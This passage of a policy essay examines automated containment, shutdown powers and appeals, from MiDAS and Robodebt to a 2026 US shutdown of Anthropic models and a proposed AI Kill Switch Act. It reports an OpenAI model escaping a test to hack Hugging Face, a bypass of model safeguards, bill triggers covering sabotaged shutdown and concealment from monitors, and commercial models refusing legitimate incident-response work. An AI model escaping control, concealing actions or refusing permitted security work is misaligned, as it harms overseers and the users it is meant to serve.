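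### Two failures by security companies

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. The software removed the file automatically, and computers running Windows XP lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. Some organisations, including hospitals, lost the use of thousands of machines at once. The error was obvious to users because their computers stopped working. McAfee withdrew the update within hours and offered within days to reimburse home users for repairs.

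The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was much larger but wasn't a false positive, because the software hadn't mistaken anything for a threat. That day CrowdStrike sent out a new detection file for its EDR program. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file referred to 21 pieces of information about each event, but the program supplied only 20. Testing hadn't exposed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value for the 21st. When the program tried to read the missing value, it crashed and took the whole computer down with it, because part of the program runs deep inside Windows.

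CrowdStrike's update affected over 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected machines were back online. CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once. Afterwards, it began releasing such files in stages and let customers choose when to install them.

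### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish benefit fraud. The agency needed money. In 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. The software looked for discrepancies between claims and employers' wage records, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found one. It automatically classed claimants as fraudsters if they didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post. It did the same to people who ticked certain answers, even if they also stated that the mistake was unintentional. The software could not assess intent, which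 separates fraud from error.

MiDAS then issued the decision, usually at night. It ended any current benefits and demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the system had the tax authorities divert their refunds to the agency, which could then take part of their wages. MiDAS went further than containment because it also imposed the final penalty.

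Consultants had told the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the punishment too harsh. The consultants also recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. The agency automated the decisions without requiring that review, and so lost the hesitation that human enforcers can provide.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that software alone had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The 93% error rate given in many accounts covers only the first 22,427 automatic decisions the agency reviewed, according to the Associated Press (2017). Most of the people the agency cleared of fraud had received money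 they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to cheat.

The lower figure for cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped, though the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case. The figure also shows that a reviewer may add little, because staff who decided cases themselves applied the same rules as the software, including the rule that failing to respond counted as fraud.

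The errors came to light as claimants contested the findings and their lawyers discovered that the state couldn't produce evidence. In December 2014, the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. He filed a class action on 9 September 2015, and three weeks later the agency declared its decisions void, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). By then it had switched off automatic fraud decisions.

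Refunds took longer. The agency was repaying $20.8 million in August 2017, and in February 2019 it was still looking for roughly 500 people it owed money (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). Meanwhile, some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. The state settled the class action for $20 million in October 2022 (State of Michigan, 2022), and a court approved the deal in January 2024. Only about 3,000 people could share the money, because an earlier ruling had excluded anyone the state had first collected from before 9 March 2015.

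### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The agency left it to the student to prove otherwise, if necessary with payslips from years before.

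The scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people, according to a government statement quoted by SBS. From late 2016, many of them told the press about false debts. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be lawful, but the scheme continued until November 2019. That month the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized.

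A year later, according to The Conversation, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. It paid the A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A royal commission published a scathing report in July 2023, and claimants then appealed against the first settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million, subject to court approval. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives the total for this new settlement as A$548.5 million, including costs.

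### Do paying customers get faster corrections?

The table below counts the time from the first errors in each case.

| Case | Operator stopped the error after | Repairs or refunds | Compensation for other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Hours | Days | Offer to home users within days |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | About 99% of machines back after 10 days | No general payment |
| MiDAS | 22 months | Most refunds after about 4 years | Just over 10 years |
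| Robodebt | About 4 years | Refunds after about 5 years | Interest after about 7 years, further settlement agreed after 10 |

Companies may fix errors quickly because their customers pay them and can leave, while people who need unemployment benefit cannot choose another agency. But these are only four cases, picked because they became notorious, and the two pairs also differ in other ways.

One difference is that CrowdStrike's error was easier to see than Michigan's. Millions of computers crashed on the same morning, and it was obvious that CrowdStrike had caused it. Michigan accused each claimant separately, and some never saw the accusation. Teddy Broe missed his because the agency had sent it to an online account he no longer used. Claimants who did see theirs couldn't tell that 85% of the others were wrong too.

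Another difference is whether the operator benefited from the errors. CrowdStrike gained nothing from a crash, whereas Michigan collected penalties from the people it wrongly accused. CrowdStrike could also treat the failure as a bug, because nobody had intended what the software did. Michigan's MiDAS did what the agency had specified, so to correct it, officials had to admit that their policy was wrong.

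Customers' freedom to leave may also matter less than the hypothesis assumes. Few of CrowdStrike's customers left after the outage, partly because replacing such software throughout a company is expensive. Paying customers also didn't quickly recover their losses from the outage. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike that October. Passengers stranded at airports had no contract with CrowdStrike and benefited from the quick repair only because the airlines did.

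Unemployed people in Michigan couldn't leave the state's system, yet the state stopped its errors about twice as fast as Australia did. Michigan's agency answered to a federal department that reviewed its automatic decisions, and a member of Congress pressed for an inquiry. In Australia, the national government ran the system itself. Outside supervision may therefore partly substitute for people's ability to leave, although two cases can't establish that.

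A better test would be a bank that wrongly freezes accounts one at a time. Its customers pay and can leave, but only the affected customer sees each mistake. If the bank corrected those errors as quickly as CrowdStrike corrected its own, that would support the hypothesis. If it took months, visibility would be the better explanation.

### Do errors weaken the operator?

Scandals hurt all four operators, and some had to give up part of their control, as CrowdStrike did over the timing of its updates. Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest only on discrepancies a computer has identified. The state also replaced several of the unemployment agency's leaders, but it still relies on automation, and hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a new system.

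The individuals responsible often fared better than the institutions, whose settlements taxpayers funded. Chief Judge Sutton (2023), writing for a federal appeals court, held that two Michigan supervisors weren't liable to the four remaining claimants, who hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. The contractors who built and managed MiDAS argued that the agency had set the rules. In Australia, Scott Morrison was minister for social services while officials were designing Robodebt, and he became prime minister in 2018 while it was still running.

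In Australia, a court case stopped the Robodebt scheme while the government that had created it was still in office, but the royal commission came only after voters had replaced that government in 2022. Announcing the A$475 million settlement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the new attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, blamed the "disastrous policies of the former Liberal government". New leaders have good reason to investigate their predecessors' mistakes, but an operator whom nobody can replace never faces such an inquiry.

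Frequent errors might even help a dishonest operator, by making deliberate action look accidental. None of the four cases shows anyone doing this, but suppose a company's system wrongly contains 1% of employees a year, at random, and 20 employees are trying to form a union. There is an 18% chance that the system will wrongly contain at least one of them within the year, so if one organiser loses access, the head of security can plausibly blame the software. With an error rate of 0.01%, the chance would be only 0.2%, and the same event would look much more suspicious.

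An operator can pass off isolated lockouts of organisers as mistakes, but not a campaign against them. If mistakes are random and occur at the 1% rate, the probability that at least five of the 20 organisers lose access in one year is about one in 730,000. The operator might reply that the mistakes aren't random, because organisers send unusually many messages and so trigger the rules more often. To test this, an outsider would need access to the logs to check whether other employees who send as many messages lose access just as often.

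Logs also mattered in Michigan, where the agency disputed that software had decided some of the cases. Its witness reviewed Kristen Mendyk's file and concluded that an examiner had found her guilty of fraud. But the district court noticed that each change in her case's status was labeled "batch", which marked automatic steps. The changes had happened within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

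## Can the people and firms that are shut out appeal?

Michigan's false fraud findings came to light because some claimants contested them. An appeal can correct a single mistake and can also reveal that an operator is misusing a system. Both depend on contestability, which is the practical ability of those affected to learn of an action, challenge it before someone independent, and have it reversed in time to matter. Contestability requires six things, which the example of the clerk locked out by the firm's security software can illustrate.

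- Notice. The clerk has to know that the firm has blocked the account, and not assume that the network is down.
- Reasons. "Suspicious activity" gives the clerk nothing to answer. "Sign-in from a new country, then bulk copying" does.
- Access to the evidence. The clerk can explain the sign-in as a business trip only by matching the hotel booking to the logs.
- An independent reviewer. If the clerk was copying proof that the head of security takes bribes, the appeal must not go to the head of security.
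- A pause or a fast ruling. Pausing containment during an appeal is dangerous if the target really is an intruder, so in an emergency the reviewer usually has to be quick instead.
- A remedy. The reviewer must be able to restore access, and somebody may have to pay for the damage. A reviewer who can only recommend release leaves the choice with the operator.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take its two newest AI models offline. Officials made the decision, and no automated system detected or contained anything. The case is therefore evidence about who can trigger a shutdown and how little time there is to challenge one, not about how automated systems behave.

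Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both were the same model underneath. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

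The Commerce Department's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the models. It applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as NewsTimes (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the department probably chose this kind of letter because it takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need.

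The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials called the controls a last resort after hours of talks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*) that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Both sides could be describing the same calls, since Amodei reportedly argued that the flaw was narrow and officials may have heard that as a refusal.

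Anthropic had only a few hours' notice and little detail to respond to. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had to base its response on a report it believed was behind the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the flaw and the controls. The government may have wanted to protect a source, but a company can't rebut a suspicion it hasn't heard. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could have tested the claim without making it public.

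No such reviewer was involved. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic later published test results that cast doubt on that evaluation. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the one demonstration of an attack that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

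The only known court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It had serious arguments. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, yet restricted foreign nationals from every country. The essay also doubts that letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it. But Congress has exempted export controls from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, which made Legion's case harder to bring. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in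 Law360* (2026) from its law firm, Spencer Fane, so the judge never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Access returned through negotiation. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

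By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests than before. It had also promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises expanded cooperation that had begun long before. Anthropic also says it wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Still, having its best product offline put the company in a weak negotiating position. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing regime, and that companies would now avoid crossing the White House.

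Kessler told Congress much the same, saying companies knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process for new models. The government therefore gained influence over AI companies from the episode, and no court ruled on how it had done so. This influence isn't yet entrenchment, because voters can still replace the government. It would start to become entrenchment if the companies that feared such a letter were also those that voters, journalists or opposition parties relied on to hold officials to account.

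### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government an explicit power to shut down AI systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that AI systems increasingly act on their own and that no law requires their developers to keep a working way of stopping them. It cites two recent events. In June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and in July an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors want clear authority and a clear process. They also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

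The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that Lieu posted covers companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to shut the system down, cut off its users, or suspend a single account. The secretary of homeland security would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and so would help decide who is subject to the secretary's own orders.

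An order requires a "covered incident", which has to happen outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
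- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover a customer service agent that closes complaints unanswered because it has learned to aim for a short queue. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the secretary would be the first to judge whether it was.

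In other respects the trigger is narrow. It isn't clear that either of the summer's incidents would have qualified, though Lieu's office says the bill addresses both. Fable answered requests it should have refused, which is different from pursuing a goal of its own, and Amazon's researchers were testing it at the time. The OpenAI breach began inside a test and involved a model the company had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The government could argue that the test ended once the agent entered another company's network. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so officials who couldn't meet its conditions could send another letter like the one in June.

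The secretary decides, acting through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. All four work for the president. The bill doesn't require an outside expert to confirm that an incident took place.

The company then has 48 hours to petition the same secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to rule, and the law treats silence as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. If this timetable had applied to the order of 12 June, Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening, 14 June, to petition and would have had a ruling or an automatic refusal by 19 June. The deadline for going to court would have been 11 August, six weeks after the models were back online.

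There is a good argument for not pausing an order during an appeal. If an AI system really is out of control, letting a company keep it running by filing a petition would defeat the purpose of the power. The silence rule also has some justification, since without it an agency could leave a petition open for months by never answering. But the rule lets the secretary reject an appeal without reading it. The bill also sets no deadline for the court and no date on which an order expires. Appeals courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and nothing in the bill forbids that, but the company would have to persuade judges within days to second-guess the government on national security.

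Companies would rarely risk disobeying an order in the meantime, because the penalty could reach $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum penalty is nearly 15 times its daily revenue from that system. For a company that earns $50 billion a year from its system, or $137 million a day, the maximum is about 15% of that daily revenue. The penalty is therefore a much weaker deterrent for the largest developers, although the attorney general could also take them to court.

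Of the six requirements, the bill best meets the one for notice. The company must, as far as practicable, tell users about the order and how it affects them. The secretary must explain the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that report and doesn't require the secretary to give the company reasons or evidence. The first reviewer isn't independent, but the court is. The bill's only remedy is lifting the order, with no compensation for a mistaken shutdown.

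The bill gives users no appeal. After an incident, the secretary could order a company to suspend particular accounts that the secretary had identified as a risk, including a risk of breaking the company's own terms of service. Only the company could petition or use the bill's route to court. If it chose not to, in order to stay on good terms with the government, the account holder would have to find some other legal basis for a challenge, as Legion did. The government could not lawfully use this power to silence a critic without a covered incident and a proportionate response. But once it had declared an incident, the person it cut off would depend on a company with little reason to object.

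In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

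### European rights against automated decisions

EU law mostly gives rights to the people affected by automated decisions, whereas the American bill gives its appeal to the developer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people refuse decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person has consented. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

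Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. All three laws let people complain to a public authority about a breach, but only the DSA provides for certified outside bodies that settle individual disputes out of court.

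| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Individuals | People affected by listed high-risk systems | Individuals and firms that use a platform |
| Notice | General notice that automated decisions take place | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Notice of each restriction |
| Reasons | Meaningful information about the logic | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The facts relied on and whether software was involved |
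| Evidence | A copy of one's own data, within limits | None | None beyond the stated facts |
| Reviewer, apart from public authorities | A person at the same company | None | Platform staff, then a certified outside body |
| Speed | No pause, and usually a month to answer requests | No pause or deadline | No pause, and normally 90 days at the outside body |
| Remedy | A new decision, and damages through the courts | An explanation | Reversal by the platform, which can ignore the outside body |

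The GDPR's weak point is the word "solely", because a company can have a person approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The right also applies only to decisions with serious effects, and containment is often temporary. Freezing somebody's only bank account for three weeks probably qualifies, but locking the clerk out for a morning probably doesn't, even if a morning was all the head of security needed to delete the invoices.

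Article 14 of the AI Act helps the clerk even less, because it ensures that somebody on the operator's side can stop the system but gives the people the system has contained no right to call on that person. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, along with the other high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare. Article 86 was not part of the proposed delay, but it depends on the same list of high-risk systems. The credit-scoring entry on that list excludes software that detects financial fraud, so a customer whose bank froze their account after a fraud alert might not get an explanation under Article 86.

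The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to providing a full appeal. A platform must accept complaints for six months after a restriction, and it can't let software alone decide them. But a chatbot that answers each user in private probably isn't an online platform under the law, in which case people who lose their AI accounts can't use these procedures.

European law would not have helped a company in Anthropic's position in June. People, rather than an automated system, had made the decision, and the GDPR and the AI Act both exclude national security. A government therefore faces the fewest of these checks in national security, where it has the strongest means of shutting others out.

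### What a low reversal rate means

Platforms reversed nearly 50 million of their own decisions in the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, about 30% of those that users had contested, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

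In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. The reversals were equal to 3.3% of appeals and roughly one in every 850 bans.

Platforms don't necessarily make far more mistakes than Anthropic. Only a tiny, determined minority of users take a dispute to an outside body, and they probably have better cases than most. Some also win whether or not the platform's original decision was right, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, finds for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content. Many of the accounts an AI company bans, on the other hand, may belong to spammers who appeal because they lose nothing by trying.

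A low reversal rate is ambiguous even within one company. Let w be the share of appeals that come from people whom the operator wrongly contained, and c the chance that the reviewer recognises such a mistake. If the reviewer never releases anyone who deserved containment, the reversal rate is

R = w × c.

A 3.3% success rate for appeals could mean that 3.3% of appellants are innocent and the reviewer recognises all of them, or that a third are innocent and the reviewer recognises one in ten. In Anthropic's case, that is the difference between about 1,700 and about 17,000 wrongly banned people among those who appealed. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which is correct.

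They also don't cover the 96% of banned accounts whose holders never appealed. If those holders were innocent as often as the appellants in the first reading, there would be another 46,000 mistakes. The true number could be lower, because a spammer with thousands of accounts may open new ones instead of appealing, or higher, because innocent people may not know that they can appeal or may not expect it to help. A lack of appeals doesn't show that the decisions were right. Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed most of the automatic fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

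Someone outside the company could estimate how often the system is wrong (w) by drawing a random sample of contained accounts, including those whose holders never appealed, and judging each without knowing what the company had decided. They could separately estimate the share of mistakes that reviewers notice (c) by planting known mistakes in the appeals queue, as Bono did with security analysts.

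An accurate overall reversal rate can still conceal deliberate abuse. Suppose an operator wrongly bans 20 critics and rejects all 20 of their appeals. Among 52,000 appeals, granting those 20 would have raised the reversal rate by less than 0.04 percentage points. An operator could therefore publish honest statistics and run a fair appeals process for nearly everyone while keeping its critics out. To detect this, an outsider would need to compare the outcomes of the critics' appeals with those of similar appeals from other people.

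## Can a private company use containment to hold its customers?

If an AI company bans someone by mistake, that person can usually open an account with a competitor the same day, without waiting for the appeal. A firm that keeps its mail, files and security with one supplier can't leave so quickly. If leaving is expensive enough, the supplier can raise prices or ignore complaints and still keep the firm as a customer. The supplier can also suspend the firm's account, which gives the firm a reason to limit its complaints.

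### Where a supplier's power comes from

Security software must be able to inspect and stop the other programs on a computer, so whoever controls the software can do the same. The supplier normally keeps part of that control after the sale through updates, which few customers inspect. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, one faulty update file crashed millions of computers.

A supplier's detection rules also determine what counts as a threat on other people's computers, and that could include a competitor's product. In 2016 Malwarebytes, which sells anti-malware software, changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", and its software began to quarantine two products from a competitor, Enigma Software. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes had done this to hurt Enigma's business. Malwarebytes denied it and claimed the immunity that US law gives companies that filter objectionable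 material. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the immunity doesn't cover blocking a competitor for anticompetitive reasons, but it didn't decide whether Malwarebytes had done so.

Cloud suppliers can suspend accounts. Many firms use one sign-in for mail, documents and video calls, so suspending it stops most of their office work at once. The supplier also stores their documents.

Switching costs make it harder for customers to leave a supplier, even one that charges more than its competitors. Suppose that changing suppliers would cost a firm $400 for each of its 5,000 employees, or $2 million in total. If the firm plans five years ahead, its present supplier can charge up to $400,000 a year more than a competitor before switching would save the firm money.

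A planned move costs $2 million, but a firm that loses its account overnight has to move within days, perhaps without its files, and could lose far more. It could protect itself by keeping a second system ready. If a suspension would cost $10 million, a second system that costs $200,000 a year is worth buying only if the chance of a suspension is above 2% a year. Most firms would guess that the chance is much lower and do without, so they would have no alternative if they were suspended.

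### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation treats them worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A supplier has more reason to listen to a customer who could leave.

A supplier's power over its customers therefore lasts while leaving is expensive and nobody with power over the supplier takes up their complaints. A cheaper way to switch or a court that acts quickly would weaken that power. Hirschman also saw that a little competition can make things worse for those who stay. If the most demanding customers leave first, the supplier loses the people who would have complained most effectively and may be glad to see them go.

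### Three disputes over Microsoft's services

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). That May, the Associated Press report *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) quoted court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

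Microsoft (2025) replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "sanctioned official" losing access. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also denied cutting off the court. Both accounts could be true, since one official could have lost access while the court kept its service.

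They leave open who made the decision. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the court had, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). One MP objected that Khan would hardly have given up his account by choice. Microsoft later called its evidence to the committee inaccurate, so Milward's answer doesn't settle who decided. But even if an administrator at the court disabled the account, the pressure to do so came from Washington.

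The Indian refiner Nayara Energy, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations according to S&P Global, lost much more. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, including staff email. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported that Nayara said it could not reach its own data although it had fully paid for its licences. Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary communications.

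Nayara also petitioned the Delhi High Court. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft said it was committed to supporting its customers in India and in discussions with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara then withdrew its petition, so no judge ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

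In Hirschman's terms, complaining worked for Nayara because a court took up the complaint. But shipowners had also backed away from Nayara, and restoring its email didn't fix that. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara had to cut production because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and the company lacked storage for its fuel.

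Microsoft withdrew services from a unit of the Israeli defence ministry for reasons other than sanctions. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He wrote that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, and that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

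The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre in early August, soon after the first article, and planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit lost a supplier through the suspension but kept its recordings. Nayara had only ten days between the sanctions and the suspension, and said it still could not access its data at the end of that period.

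### What automation would change

People made the decisions in all three cases, so none of them was automated containment. Software could have made some of those decisions much faster. A supplier's software could compare its customer list with every new sanctions list and suspend any match the same day. The ICC and Microsoft had weeks to discuss what to do about Khan, but an automated system would have left no time for that.

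It would also affect the wrong customers. Sanctioned customers are as rare as real attacks in a company's logs, so even software that seldom made a wrong match could suspend mostly innocent people. A clerk comparing addresses could clear most of them in minutes, but somebody has to do this before the suspension.

The Israeli case would be harder to automate. Smith said that Microsoft reviewed its own business records without opening the customer's files, and that The Guardian's sources had information the company couldn't see. Software that looked for mass surveillance would have to read customers' data or guess from signs such as how much storage they use. A bank that records its customer service calls might show much the same signs.

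Automation could also protect some customers, however. A rule that applies to everybody makes it harder for a supplier to suspend a small customer while sparing a large one that did the same thing. That protection depends on outsiders seeing both the rule and the list of exemptions, because the supplier can exempt its best customers.

### When the filter refuses to help

Software made the decisions when Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to investigate the July 2026 break-in, which a combination of OpenAI models had carried out. Its security team wanted the models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. This meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and the suppliers' filters blocked the requests.

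Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Fortune (2026), the company later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so they didn't have to send the credentials in the log to another company, and they finished in hours what would usually take days.

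The refusals were a kind of false positive, and nobody at Anthropic was trying to hold or punish Hugging Face. But they came when waiting for an appeal would have been useless. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and it sent its feedback to the suppliers. It advises other companies to test a model they can run themselves before they are attacked.

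Hugging Face, whose business is sharing AI models, can follow that advice more easily than the rural hospital with nobody watching its alerts overnight. The hospital would need suitable hardware and someone who knows how to use it. If companies with strong security teams respond to refusals by running their own models, the suppliers may hear less about the problem from the people who can describe it best, which is the danger Hirschman identified.

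An open-weight model also gives a customer only partial independence. Its developer can't switch off a copy already downloaded, but can decline to release the next version. That hardly matters for analysing one intrusion, but it may matter a good deal to a company that has to keep up with attackers for years.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest dispute over a supplier's limits involved the US military, which began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it be allowed to use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

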